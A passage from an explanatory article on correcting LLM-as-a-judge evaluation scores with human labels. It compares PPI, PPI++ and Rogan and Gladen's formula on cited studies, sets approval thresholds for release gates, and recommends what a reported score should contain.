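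PPI is easier to use with graded scores because it only needs numbers to subtract. Suppose a judge gives 2,000 summaries an average score of 0.72. On 100 labeled summaries, the judge's average is 0.70 and the human average is 0.62, a difference of 0.08, so the corrected score is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64. If the differences between judge and human scores on individual summaries have a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin of error is about 0.04.

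Rogan and Gladen's formula extends to several categories, but the team then has to estimate how often the judge confuses each category with every other. The five-option factuality template has 20 such rates, and some of them are for letters that people rarely choose.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge sorting 1,000 conference papers into six grades, with 200 human labels. On average, the correction brought the counts for most grades closer to the true totals. But for "weak reject", the true count was 300, and the average count was 322 before correction and 280 after. The published standard error, from ten runs, implies that the corrected count varied by about 37 papers from run to run, which is more than the uncorrected average's error of 22.

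### Tests of the methods on real comparisons

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large random samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan and Gladen's formula. PPI++ is more precise still, and for pass-or-fail verdicts no standard method can beat it in large samples. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan and Gladen's formula gave intervals about ten times as wide as PPI++ did.

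They then used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Chatbot Arena responses by Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. They had about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | 76–96 points |

An interval 96 points wide is useless. Human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so these judges added no precision, even with PPI++. GPT-5.2's J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 across the three pairs, which is too low for it to add much. For one pair, its raw scores were also so biased that intervals based on them never contained the human win rate.

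*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the methods on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known right answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
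| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge scored the wrong model higher, and correcting both scores with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, the value in the table, so the shared correction only enlarged a gap that already had the wrong sign. Using separate error rates avoided the false certainty but made the interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but not its size.

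The warning signs were weaker in math, where the judge's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar error rates as necessary but not sufficient for sharing them.

Correcting each model's score separately can also make a ranking worse if there are few labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models from Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the labels for the correction. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, raw scores never reproduced the complete human ranking, while corrected scores did so in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, raw scores reproduced it in 86% of trials and corrected scores in 46%. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already nearly right, so the correction mostly added noise. With 40% of the labels, the correction helped again,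 raising the share from 61% to 75%.

The invented ranking of models A and B is just as uncertain. With 200 randomly sampled labels for each model, B's corrected lead of 4.5 points has a margin of error of more than 10 points under Rogan and Gladen's formula. After the correction, the team has good reason not to trust A's lead, but it can't conclude that B is better.

On this evidence, PPI++ is the best default when a team can label a random sample from each model. Rogan and Gladen's formula suits a team that must reuse an older labeled set with a different share of bad outputs, as long as the judge is accurate and its error rates haven't changed.

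### Deciding whether a product meets a limit

A release gate needs a decision as well as an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs that the judge marks as failures.

Suppose at most 25% of a product's outputs may be bad. The judge in the example fails 69.6% of bad outputs and 5.2% of good ones, so it would fail 0.25 × 0.696 + 0.75 × 0.052 = 21.3% of outputs from a product exactly at the limit. The method sets the threshold for approval below 21.3% to allow for uncertainty in the test set and the error rates. With 1,000 test outputs, 200 labels and a 5% risk of approving a product at the limit, the product is approved only if the judge fails at most about 17.1% of its outputs.

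Model A doesn't pass, because the judge failed 20% of its outputs. Its estimated failure rate is 23%, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a rate above the 25% limit. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model could pass if the judge failed up to 19.2% of its outputs, so two points of the safety margin come from having only 200 labels. The method is less likely than PPI to approve a product that meets the 25% limit, but it shows how each of the judge's error rates affects the decision.

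### What no correction repairs

All these methods move the judge's score toward the human labels, even when the labels measure the wrong thing. If labelers who were supposed to check facts rewarded a confident tone instead, the corrected score tracks confident tone more closely.

A change in the kinds of mistakes a product makes can also invalidate the correction. Suppose a support chatbot invents prices and policies equally often, and the judge catches 90% of the invented prices but only 20% of the invented policies. The judge's specificity is then 55%. If its sensitivity is 95% and 80% of the outputs are good, the judge passes 85% of them all, and the formula correctly returns 80%.

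A new version then invents only policies but gives just as many bad answers as before. The judge passes 92% of its answers, and the formula with the old specificity gives (0.92 − 0.45) / 0.50 = 94%, so the corrected score rises 14 points with no change in quality. Training a model on the judge's verdicts, as in the joke-writing experiment, can cause the same problem. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, which helps if the team knows which groups matter and has labels for each.

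Changing the judge, even just by editing its template, also changes its error rates. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), adding more "yes" than "no" examples to a judge's prompt raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another. The study tested only one judge, but the effect is large enough that a team should measure the error rates again after any edit. The team can do this without new human labels by running the new judge on the stored labeled outputs.

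A correction also cannot separate outputs that the judge scores alike. *Who Drifted* (2026) adjusted the ratings of a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to match those of a stronger judge. The adjustment removed the cheap judge's average bias on every quality tested. The adjusted ratings worked well as a substitute for the stronger judge's ratings of helpfulness and complexity, but not of verbosity, because the cheap judge's original ratings barely reflected differences in verbosity.

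### What a reported score should contain

A reader should be able to see what the score measures, how the team corrected it and how many human labels support it. For model A, a complete report could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property and target | Share of answers that agree with the reference, as labeled by two support specialists |
| Raw result | Judge passed 800 of 1,000 outputs, with no missing verdicts |
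| Corrected result | 77%, 95% interval 72% to 82% |
| Method | PPI, using labels on this model's own outputs |
| Labeled set | 200 outputs chosen at random, 154 good and 46 bad |
| Sensitivity | 146 of 154, or 95% (interval 90% to 97%) |
| Specificity | 32 of 46, or 70% (interval 55% to 81%) |
| Uncertainty included | Choice of test outputs and labeled outputs, but not repeated runs of the judge |
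| Judge and scorer | Exact model version, settings, template, score map, library version and date |

A comparison between models should include these figures for each model, along with the estimated difference and its interval. If both models answered the same questions, the calculation should keep each pair of answers together, because some questions are harder for both. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with an interval. If J is low or clearly differs between them, the team should make a weaker claim rather than pick the method that gives the most favorable result.
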